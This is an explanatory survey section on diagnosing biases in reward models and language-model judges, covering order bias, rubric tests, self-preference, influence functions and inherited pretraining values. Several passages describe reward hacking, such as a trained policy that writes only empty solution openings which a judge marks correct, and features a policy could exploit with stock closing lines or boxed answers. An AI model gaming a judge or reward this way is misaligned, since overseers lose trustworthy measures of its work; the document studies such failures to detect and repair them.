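*IR³* presents a method for investigators who can sample from a policy before and after RLHF but cannot see the reward model. Beigi and colleagues train a new network on sets of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained policy and the rest from the original. The network learns to give the trained policy's response the highest score. Its scores should reflect what RLHF encouraged, and the researchers break them down with a sparse autoencoder.

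They add a term to the autoencoder's training that penalises errors in the reconstructed score as well as errors in the activation. In the three-feature example, this would push the residual's contribution of 0.35 towards zero, even if the residual stayed the same size. The term is a sensible addition when the goal is to explain a score, because an ordinary autoencoder may use most of its dictionary on differences that don't affect the head's output.

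After flagging the suspect features, they divide the reconstructed reward into a clean part and a hacking part. They propose four repairs:

- training the policy further on the clean part alone
- subtracting the hacking part as a penalty
- capping the hacking part while maximising the clean one
- fine-tuning the policy on its own responses that earn their reward legitimately

They report that the reconstructed reward correlates with the real one at 0.89 or higher, that the flagged features detect hacked outputs with over 90% precision, and that the repairs keep the policy's capabilities within 3% of the original. The tests covered three known problems: over-optimisation of a synthetic reward, excessive length and unnecessary refusals. The diagnosis requires examples of hacking, so these results don't show that it would find a problem nobody had noticed.

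A more basic problem is that the method explains how the policy changed, which may not match what the reward model prefers. Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-n selection made the word "AI" more common even when the reward model gave it a lower score, because the policy's better answers happened to contain it. A reward reconstructed from those outputs would probably favour the word. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behaviour and say they don't need the original. That is reasonable for repairing a policy, but finding out whether the reward model is at fault does require the original.

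### When the label does not fit

An autoencoder's features come without names. Researchers usually show a language model some of the text that most strongly activates a feature and ask it to describe the feature. That description becomes part of the diagnosis, and it can be wrong.

The label on the top-ranked feature in *SAFER* is probably misleading. GPT-4o described the feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its s value of +0.59 means it is much more active in the chosen responses, which are supposed to be the safe ones. It more likely responds to answers that discuss harm in order to refuse or warn. Someone who trusted the label would conclude that the reward model rewards harmful content.

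Two of SARM's features raise similar doubts. GPT-4o labelled one as concerning ethics, privacy and communication, but the first sample of text that activates it is a stock closing line inviting further questions. The other has a label about calculations and programming, but two of its three samples end with a boxed answer. Wu and colleagues found that one Skywork model preferred boxed answers, so this feature could be responding to the box rather than to mathematical content. Both features have positive weights, so if they respond to the closing line and the box, a policy could raise its score by adding those to its responses.

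Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings of 500 features with human ratings and found that over 80% were identical. Both sets of ratings could still be wrong in the same way, because the samples contain many attributes at once. Counterfactual pairs are a better test. The investigator can add the closing line to a few hundred answers unrelated to ethics and see whether the feature becomes active.

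Feature searches can also find very little. Wang and colleagues report that their initial search through features was mostly unproductive. They found the preference for triple spaces by having a language model propose attributes. An autoencoder learns features that help to reconstruct many activations, so it may have no separate feature for an attribute as rare as triple spacing. The auditing exercise at Anthropic was more successful, but the researcher was looking for a concept that the training documents discussed at length.

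Removing a direction just before the head has the same effect as changing the head's weights, from (0.5, 0.2) to (0, 0.2) in the first example. Even if the direction is labeled correctly and the edit succeeds, the result shows only that information about the attribute reaches the end of the network, not which words it came from or which layers computed it.

Activation patching can help locate where the model represents the error. The investigator runs the reward model on both responses in a counterfactual pair, copies the activation at one layer and position from one run into the other, and measures how much of the score gap this transfers. If a bold phrase adds 0.8 to the score and copying the layer 10 activation at that phrase transfers 0.6, most of the effect passes through that point. Repeating this across layers and positions shows which ones carry the error. Fein and colleagues say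 they do not try to explain circuits, the chains of components that compute a result. The four autoencoder studies also work mainly with features at chosen layers, so they identify what carries an error more often than how the network produces it.

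## Diagnosing a language model used as a judge

An investigator usually can't look inside a commercial judge, but she can change any part of its prompt and run it again. She has more to check than with a reward model, whose score depends only on the prompt and the response. A judge's verdict also depends on the grading instructions, the rubric's criteria, the order of the answers, any labels or reference answer shown with them, randomness in sampling the judge's text, and the code that extracts a verdict from that text.

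She takes a few hundred pairs, including the ones that raised the suspicion, and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Repeat the identical call | Noise from sampling |
| Swap the two answers | Order bias |
| Reword the rubric but keep its meaning | Sensitivity to wording |
| Drop one criterion at a time | Which criterion carries the preference |
| Hide names and labels that identify the author | Reliance on identity |
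| Replace an answer with text that has no content | Whether the answer affects the verdict at all |
| Remove the reference answer, or put in a wrong one | Whether the reference affects the verdict |

Repeating the same call comes first because it sets the baseline for the other tests. If 10% of verdicts change with an identical prompt, a new wording that changes 12% has had almost no effect. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, so that the model always writes its most probable token, hides this noise but leaves the underlying probabilities unchanged. A judge that puts 51% on the first answer will then pick it every time, and any trivial edit can flip the verdict. At temperature 0, a better way to measure noise is to make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as adding a blank line.

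An investigator should read some of the judge's raw outputs before blaming the model. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges sometimes refused to score an input, mainly when the query involved criminal law. If the code records a refusal as a zero, the judge will seem biased against legal answers.

### Separating order from preference

In this invented example, a judge compares answers from models X and Y on 200 prompts, once with X first and once with Y first.

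| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X both times | 90 |
| Y both times | 40 |
| The first answer both times | 56 |
| The second answer both times | 14 |

X wins 146 comparisons out of 200 (73%) when it comes first, and 104 (52%) when it comes second. The average, 62.5%, is the best simple estimate of the judge's preference for X, and the 21-point gap is the effect of order.

Order bias didn't cause all 70 of the verdicts that followed position. Random changes of verdict favour the first and second positions equally often. If the 14 pairs that favoured the second answer are noise, about 14 of the 56 that favoured the first are noise too, which leaves 42 pairs for order bias. She can check this with the repeated calls, which should change about 28 verdicts out of 200. If they change far fewer, the judge probably prefers the second answer on some kinds of pair.

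As *DIAL* (2026) notes, a Bradley–Terry model can include order as an extra term:

P(first answer wins) = σ(quality of first − quality of second + b)

If we treat all the pairs as alike, the rates of 73% and 52% give X an advantage of 0.54 and the first position an advantage b of 0.46. Position therefore affects this judge's verdicts almost as much as the difference between the two models does. Running more comparisons with X always first would only make the wrong figure of 73% more precise. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaderboards make this mistake, responding to systematic bias by collecting more and more verdicts.

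Passing a swap test doesn't make a judge accurate. One that always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent.

### How large order bias is

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was an early study that swapped the order of answers, and it found that most judges favoured the answer shown first. Some newer judges favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the verdicts that changed after a swap on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries.

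| Judge | First both times | Second both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Noise can explain very little of the Claude result. *BayesJudge* describes DeepSeek's order bias as negligible. It is much smaller than Claude's, but a split of 68 to 38 would happen by chance only about once in 200 attempts.

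Published rates are hard to compare because studies measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges. The gaps ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, and the invented judge above would get 10.5. On this measure noise cancels out, but so do real biases that point in opposite directions on different pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, instead counted every verdict that failed to follow the answers when they swapped places, so its rates include noise. The average over eight judges was 31.4%, and the lowest rate was 24.4%.

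Measured order bias also depends on which pairs the judge compares. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and found order bias mostly on pairs that were close in difficulty. A judge can therefore look reliable on one dataset and useless on another. GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs on one of the long-form datasets, but that rate reflects the pairs as much as the judge.

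### Taking the rubric apart

A rubric that lists the scores from 1 to 5 is a kind of multiple-choice question, so the order of the options may affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) has a good design for testing this. Each item is scored under ten orderings that together put every score in every position equally often, and the results are compared with ten runs of one fixed ordering, which show how much variation comes from sampling alone. The same design can test the effect of reordering the criteria or using different wordings of the rubric.

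An investigator needs to measure the bias before dropping criteria from the rubric. Suppose a judge whose rubric covers accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone picks the longer answer in 70% of counterfactual pairs. Removing completeness lowers the rate to 53%, while removing any one of the other criteria leaves it between 68% and 71%. The investigator can conclude that the judge treats length as evidence of completeness. She can then rewrite that criterion, for example by listing the points an answer must cover, and measure the bias again.

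If no single deletion changes the rate, the rubric may still be responsible. Completeness and clarity might each be enough to produce the preference, so if she removed one, the other would still produce it. She should therefore also run the judge with each criterion alone and with no rubric. A preference that remains without a rubric comes from the model or from the rest of the prompt.

### Twelve biases in one benchmark

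*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated tests for 12 judge biases. The most detailed recent test is JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It excludes plain mistakes, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, because these come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning rather than a preference for something irrelevant.

One study used pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. For seven attributes of style, including length, confidence and citations, a language model removed the attribute from the better answer and added it to the worse one. For gender and race, a statement such as "I am a woman" was added before the better answer. Three other tests kept the answers the same but changed how they were presented. One swapped their order, one added a claim that most people preferred the worse answer,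 and one inserted a phrase between the answers that made the second look like a correction of the first. These three tests don't apply to reward models, which score each answer separately.

The paper's main measure, here called the flip rate, is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The last column is the resulting fall in accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts over 4,504 pairs.

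| Judge | Flip rate (%) | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2 | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2 | 766 | 303 | 10.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 12.4 | 437 | 340 | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 12.3 | 476 | 273 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8 | 444 | 222 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2 | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |

The flip rate makes the better judges look worse than they are because it counts noise as bias. Noise alone would flip about as many verdicts in one direction as in the other, and the two counts are fairly close for Kimi-K2 and Claude. Kimi-K2 has a slightly higher flip rate than DeepSeek-R1 but lost less than half as much accuracy. For all 11 judges, however, the imbalance is too large to be due to chance, so the biases are real.

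The benchmark may also make judges with weaknesses similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's seem more robust than they are. After rewriting the answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs on which Gemini still chose the better answer. They did this to ensure that the edit had not reversed the true order of quality, but it also discards any pair on which the bias led Gemini to choose the worse answer.

The order test has a different problem, because it always starts with the better answer in first place. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right on 83.0% of these pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 79.6%. After the swap, 52.8% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 9.6% of Claude's, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was right in both orders on only 39% of pairs and Claude on 72%. But this flip rate counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. A judge that favours the second answer would change from wrong to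 right, so the flip rate would barely show the strong bias that *BayesJudge* found in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Averages also hide large differences between biases. Statements of race flipped 25.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, while the claim about majority opinion flipped only 8.8%. The same majority-opinion claim flipped 22.6% of Kimi-K2's correct verdicts and 19.5% of Claude's.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a small Qwen judge on examples of these biases, and its flip rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Its accuracy was 72.1% on the original pairs and 77.4% on the altered ones. A judge that ignored the added attributes should do about equally well on both. The trained judge may have learned to penalize the attributes, though the Gemini filter could also explain some of the difference. Adding each attribute to the better answer instead would show whether the judge penalizes them.

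### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge that often picks its own model's answers may be right, if that model is better. To rule this out, an evaluator can use questions with known answers and count only the cases where the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. These cases may also occur without bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that they come from questions the judge itself got wrong, so it is probably unsure of the answer and would make many mistakes whoever had written the responses.

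That paper solves this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points are self-preference, though an investigator without the comparison might have attributed all 40 to it.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges' preference for models of their own family by having every judge score every model's answers. The invented averages below show why this helps.

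| | Answers from family A | Answers from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Judge from family B | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Both judges score A's answers higher, by 0.5 and 0.1, so A's may well be better. The 0.4 difference between these margins can't come from quality that affects both judges' scores equally. It is the sum of the two judges' leanings towards their own families, and dividing it between them would require human scores. The study also records the probability that the judge's own model assigns to each response. If the family effect shrinks once the analysis accounts for this probability, familiar wording is a more likely cause than model identity.

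Hiding the author's name tests only the effect of the name, because the judge can still recognise a model by its style. Names and other labels do affect verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. Across six judges, answers labelled as human tended to beat those labelled as coming from a language model, which tended to beat those labelled as being of unknown origin.

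### Accepting an answer with nothing in it

Some judges have a reference answer and only need to decide whether a response matches it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) shows that such judges often accept responses with no content. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only a few words to introduce a solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these responses as correct.

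In one test, 12 judges graded ten contentless responses to problems from five datasets. Some responses were just punctuation or a space, and the others were stock openings with no solution after them. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. These averages understate the danger, because a policy needs only one response that works. The most successful response on any single dataset fooled GPT-4o 53.6% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 57.7%.

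Validating the judge against human graders on ordinary responses would not have caught this failure. On 500 real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 against 0.90. Real responses nearly always contain an attempt at an answer, so the test set didn't include the kind of response that the judge got wrong.

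Zhao and colleagues also varied the prompt for two of the judges. In one test, they removed the question, leaving only the response and the reference. In another, they asked for step-by-step reasoning and took a majority vote over five outputs. The table shows the percentage of contentless responses the judges accepted.

| Problems | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote |
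|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 |
| High-school maths | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Mixed subjects | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 34.6 |
| Open-domain reasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 23.9 |

Removing the question almost eliminated the failure in mathematics, so the question is part of the cause. The judge may be solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution with the reference. This would explain why the 7B judge, with reasoning, accepted most empty responses to easy problems but few to AIME problems, which it can probably rarely solve. It doesn't explain why the 72B judge accepted 54% of empty responses to AIME problems without any reasoning. An investigator could test this explanation by replacing the question with an unrelated one. If the judge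 is solving the question it is given, its solution would no longer match the reference, and it should reject the response.

The experiment with reasoning introduced both reasoning and a vote, so it can't show which one made the judge worse. Reasoning is the more likely cause, but using a single reasoned output per response would have settled the question. Removing the question from the judge's input isn't a general fix, because many judgments outside mathematics depend on it, and the 72B judge still accepted half the empty responses on open-domain problems.

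Training helped much more, and most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on 160,000 ordinary graded examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong, which cut the share of empty responses it accepted from 12.6% to 0.1%. An earlier judge, which some of the same researchers had helped to build from the same base model using only the ordinary examples, accepted 1.1%.

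### Whether the written reason shows the cause

A judge usually gives a reason for its verdict, and diagnosis would take much less work if that reason were the actual cause. Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether it is, using 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled one answer in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed how often the judge picked the first answer, and how often the judge's reason mentioned the date.

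On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's rate changed by 71 points and GPT-4o's by 16, though none of their reasons mentioned the date. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still changed by 37 and 32 points, respectively.

The small shifts are uncertain because there are so few pairs. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also reported 16 points for GPT-4o on creative writing, but it reported 4 for a Gemini model, compared with 9 in the later paper. Preferring recent answers to factual questions is partly defensible, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but this preference is much harder to defend for stories.

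The output format may have made the reasons less informative. The prompt asked the judges for the selected response and then the reason. If they answered in that order, the reason can't have influenced the selection. Asking for the reason first makes that influence possible.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examines whether a judge's explanation changes even when its verdict doesn't. Judges compared a language model's summary with one from an older extraction method. The summaries had no labels, true labels, reversed labels, or badges that looked credible but carried no information. The badges separate the effect of a particular label from the effect of having any label. Explanations often shifted to fit the labels, though this happened less when the judge first had to write notes with quoted evidence and then score from those notes alone. Two explanations of the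 same verdict will differ a little even without labels, so the fair baseline is the difference between two unlabeled runs.

These experiments can show that a judge's stated reason is incomplete. To test the reason itself, the investigator has to change the feature it refers to and check whether the verdict changes. For example, if the stated reason for choosing an answer is that it cites a source, she removes the citation and runs the judge again. She then returns to the original pair, adds an equivalent citation to the losing answer, and reruns the judge. She needs to test many pairs, with the answers in both orders, because one changed verdict could be noise.

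Reasonable-sounding explanations of reward model scores did poorly on this test. In *RewardExplainer*, removing and adding the behaviour GPT-4o had named each moved the score in the predicted direction only 44–50% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4o was explaining another model's scores, so the figure doesn't directly apply to judges explaining their own verdicts, but self-explanations may not be much better. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites Nguyen and colleagues, who found that language models' explanations are mostly insufficient to account for the models' own outputs.

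A true reason can also fail the test. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that when several reasons are each enough for a decision, removing any one of them does not change the decision. As with the rubric's criteria, the investigator should therefore also remove the likely reasons together, and add each one separately to an answer that has none of them.

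## Tracing the error to training data, labels and the base model

An investigator can rewrite a judge's rubric in minutes and see whether a bias goes away. A reward model has no rubric, so she has to examine its preference data and the language model it was built from. The same bias can have at least four causes, and each needs a different fix.

| Origin | What she would expect to find | What to change before retraining |
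|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred the attribute | Raters also pick it in counterfactual pairs | Relabel the affected pairs |
| The attribute accompanied preferred answers | Chosen responses have it more often, but raters don't favour it in counterfactual pairs | Add pairs in which the worse response has it |
| A gap in the data | The two responses in a pair almost never differ in it | Add pairs that differ in it |
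| The base model | The base model has a similar preference before any preference training | Use another base model |

The thumbs-up signal that OpenAI suspects of contributing to GPT-4o's sycophancy would be a case of raters preferring the attribute.

An error can also come from the base model and the training data together. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, whatever formality adds to their scores cancels out, so training does not directly correct a preference for formality inherited from the base model.

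### Describing what raters could choose, and what they chose

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, ask two separate questions about a preference dataset: how do the two responses in a pair differ, and which differences predict the rater's choice? Their method reads the data and needs no reward model:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the program subtracts one response's vector from the other's.
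2. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences. On average, four are active for a given pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, holding the difference in word count fixed.

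They applied it to seven datasets. The four in the table are LMArena, which collects votes from a public chatbot comparison site; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness; and PRISM and Community Alignment, which contain conversations about values.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
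| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The refusal result probably reflects what LMArena's voters wanted. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe answers over correct refusals. The sustainability result more likely arose because sustainability tended to appear in worse answers. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and most prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so raters may have been rejecting irrelevant material. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant. Counterfactual pairs on environmental prompts would show whether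 raters dislike the topic itself.

An average can also hide disagreement between raters. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points. An estimated 18% of annotators still prefer paragraphs, so a reward model that favours lists has learned the majority's preference, not one that all raters share.

Steps 1 to 3 don't use the labels, so they can reveal gaps before anyone pays for ratings. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions, but PRISM sampled answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values. PRISM's pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as luxury against budget travel. A reward model can't learn much from either dataset about differences that its pairs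 don't contain.

The features capture about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so the list can easily miss a bias. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness, so the method won't find that raters accept confident mistakes in mathematics. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) describes an earlier method that compresses a preference dataset into written principles. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, that method produced fewer significant preferences and missed the unsafe preferences in LMArena.

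### Shortcuts written as code

A verbal description such as "emphasises sustainability" requires a language model to judge whether each response fits. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead has GPT-4o write each suspected shortcut as a line of Python, such as a test of whether a response has more than 300 words. GPT-4o sees the examples in small batches without their labels. A second language model checks the code, and *UNMASK* then runs each test on the whole dataset. It keeps a pattern if it is significantly associated with a label after correction for the number of tests, has an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and passes again on held-out data.

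The odds ratio divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether answers stay on topic, 82% of responses over 300 words are wrong, or odds of 4.6 to 1. The odds ratio is 6.39, so the odds for shorter responses are about 0.71 to 1, which means about 42% of them are wrong.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
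|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | Over 300 words | Wrong responses | 6.39 |
| Staying on topic | More than three bullet points | Wrong responses | 6.11 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Right responses | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Right responses | 22.7 |
| Factual accuracy | Section headers | Right responses | 2.83 |

None of 95 candidate patterns survived for precise instructions.

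Ravuru and Srivastava say that the program recovers known reward-model biases, but they ran no reward model on these data. RewardBench 2 is a test set, so the results show which shortcuts would raise a reward model's score on it. Long answers lose in the on-topic part, so a reward model that penalises length could gain accuracy there without understanding the topic. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models do penalise length. The apologies are less suspicious, since the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, and refusals often include an apology.

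An association in training data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested classifiers by having GPT-4o edit a pattern out of a text while preserving the correct label. In film reviews, the patterns were words such as "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Removing them hardly changed the predictions of BERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. This is limited evidence that BERT didn't rely on those words, because the edited review had to stay positive or negative, and other sentiment words could have led to the same prediction.

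The better example comes from a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns the program selected, while RoBERTa, a related model, relied on only six. Both were trained on the same data, so a model's starting point or training settings must affect which patterns it learns to rely on. The language-model calls for a full run cost about $10.

### What reward models memorise

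A shortcut learned from the data should fail on exceptions, and a reward model can reduce its training loss by memorising those. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measure this for each preference pair:

memorisation = (average probability given to the rater's choice when the pair is in the training data) − (the same average when it is not)

Suppose reward models give the right choice in a pair a probability of 0.9 when they have trained on that pair and 0.4 when they haven't. Memorisation is the difference, 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, memorisation is only 0.05, so the models could mostly predict the choice from other pairs.

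The researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. They kept each user's pairs together, so a model couldn't learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other choices. Then they tried to predict the results from differences in 84 attributes and from the datasets' records of users and models.

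In PRISM, which model wrote each response was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models favoured certain language models, mostly those that people also preferred. When a usually popular model lost a comparison, accuracy fell moderately on pairs in the training data and much more on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate each model's style with winning and memorise the exceptions.

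This is plausible, but better models also write better answers, so some of the identity effect could be quality that the 84 attributes don't describe. Having one language model rewrite another's answers in its own style, without changing the content, would help separate the effects of identity and quality. Community Alignment avoids this shortcut because the answers to each prompt all come from one model.

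Reward models had unusual trouble with unseen pairs from its users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and suggest that the reward models memorised the recruitment wave. Because education and recruitment round almost coincide, the data can't fully separate their effects.

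The reward models also memorised pairs with a large gap in user ratings more than pairs with similar ratings. This is partly expected on PRISM, where the training loss included the gaps, but the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not include them. On unseen pairs, the models used simple rules, such as preferring longer or more compliant answers. They had to memorise cases in which the shorter answer or the refusal won.

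A test set drawn from the same users and models as the training data will overstate how well a reward model works. Holding out whole groups of users, or every response by one language model, is a better check. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves what caused a particular bias. The estimates are also noisy, with five held-out models per pair.

### Tracing an error to single pairs

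Influence functions estimate how the reward model's loss on chosen test pairs would change if one training pair counted for slightly more during training. They do this without retraining the model.

Let θ stand for the reward model's weights, ℓ(d) for the training loss on pair d, and L for the total loss on the test pairs. Training finds the θ that minimises the average training loss. Adding ε · ℓ(d) to that average moves the minimum by about −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(d). Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the pair's loss rises fastest, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the weights move less. Multiplying the move by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence:

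influence(d) = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Suppose the model has a single weight, with ∇ℓ(d) = −0.5, H = 2 and ∇L = 0.6. The influence is −0.6 × (−0.5) / 2 = 0.15, which is positive, so giving the pair more weight would raise the test loss. The pair is harmful by this standard. Deleting it from a set of 15,000 corresponds to ε = −1/15,000 and would lower the test loss by about 0.00001. Investigators mostly use influence to rank pairs, because the effect of any one pair is this small.

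The derivation assumes that the change in weighting is tiny and that training reached the minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which isn't true of neural networks. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains 42 million weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, so H would have nearly 2 quadrillion entries. The paper replaces the inverse of H with an average of much simpler matrices, one for each training pair, and compresses every gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds.

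Two experiments tested this on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. One flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response, and the other flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. In the test pairs, the preferred response was short in the first experiment and non-sycophantic in the second. A flipped pair had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for the other scoring methods. The sycophancy result is weaker but more relevant, because an investigator could check for length by counting words.

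Min and colleagues then looked for errors in the original labels, using the test pairs with short winners.

| Pairs people checked | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This is useful for finding labels worth checking, but deleting all 100 pairs would be a mistake. The test set included only pairs in which the short answer was better, so a correctly labelled training pair in which the long answer was better can also count as harmful.

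Influence depends on the test set. As few as 50 test pairs were enough for good detection, but detection fell from 80% to 62% when pairs from another dataset replaced the length test set. The researchers also flipped the labels of harmful pairs, retrained, and found higher accuracy on the test sets. Since they had used those sets to choose which labels to flip, new pairs would be a fairer check.

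### Values carried over from pretraining

If the data don't explain a bias, the base model is a plausible cause. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues investigated whether the base model caused Llama-based reward models to prefer agency words and Gemma-based ones to prefer communion words. The gaps between the two families were about 0.4 standard deviations.

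The researchers first checked whether the difference existed before reward training. They gave their 54 prompts to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model assigned to them as an answer. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions. A similar comparison could test their suspicion that some reward models favour common words because the base model does.

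They also treated the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward. RLHF with a drift penalty changes a policy's probabilities in a known way, so for any two policies it is possible to work backwards to the reward that would turn one into the other. Apart from a constant and a scale, that reward is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios, so the researchers weight by how common the token is:

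score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. A word with p = 0.05 and q = 0.40 has a log ratio of 2.1 and scores 0.47. A junk token with probabilities of one in a quadrillion and one in a trillion has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but its score is practically zero. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

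The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues built on Llama and Gemma and trained themselves, using the same preference data and settings for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Across datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the amount of data mattered more than its source, and it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

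Since only the base model changed, it must have caused the difference in these runs. It is less clear how long the difference would last under other training methods. These runs used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights and may preserve more of the base model than full training would. Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences, but that training deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text. The measurements also cover only one-word answers.

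### Changing the origin and training again

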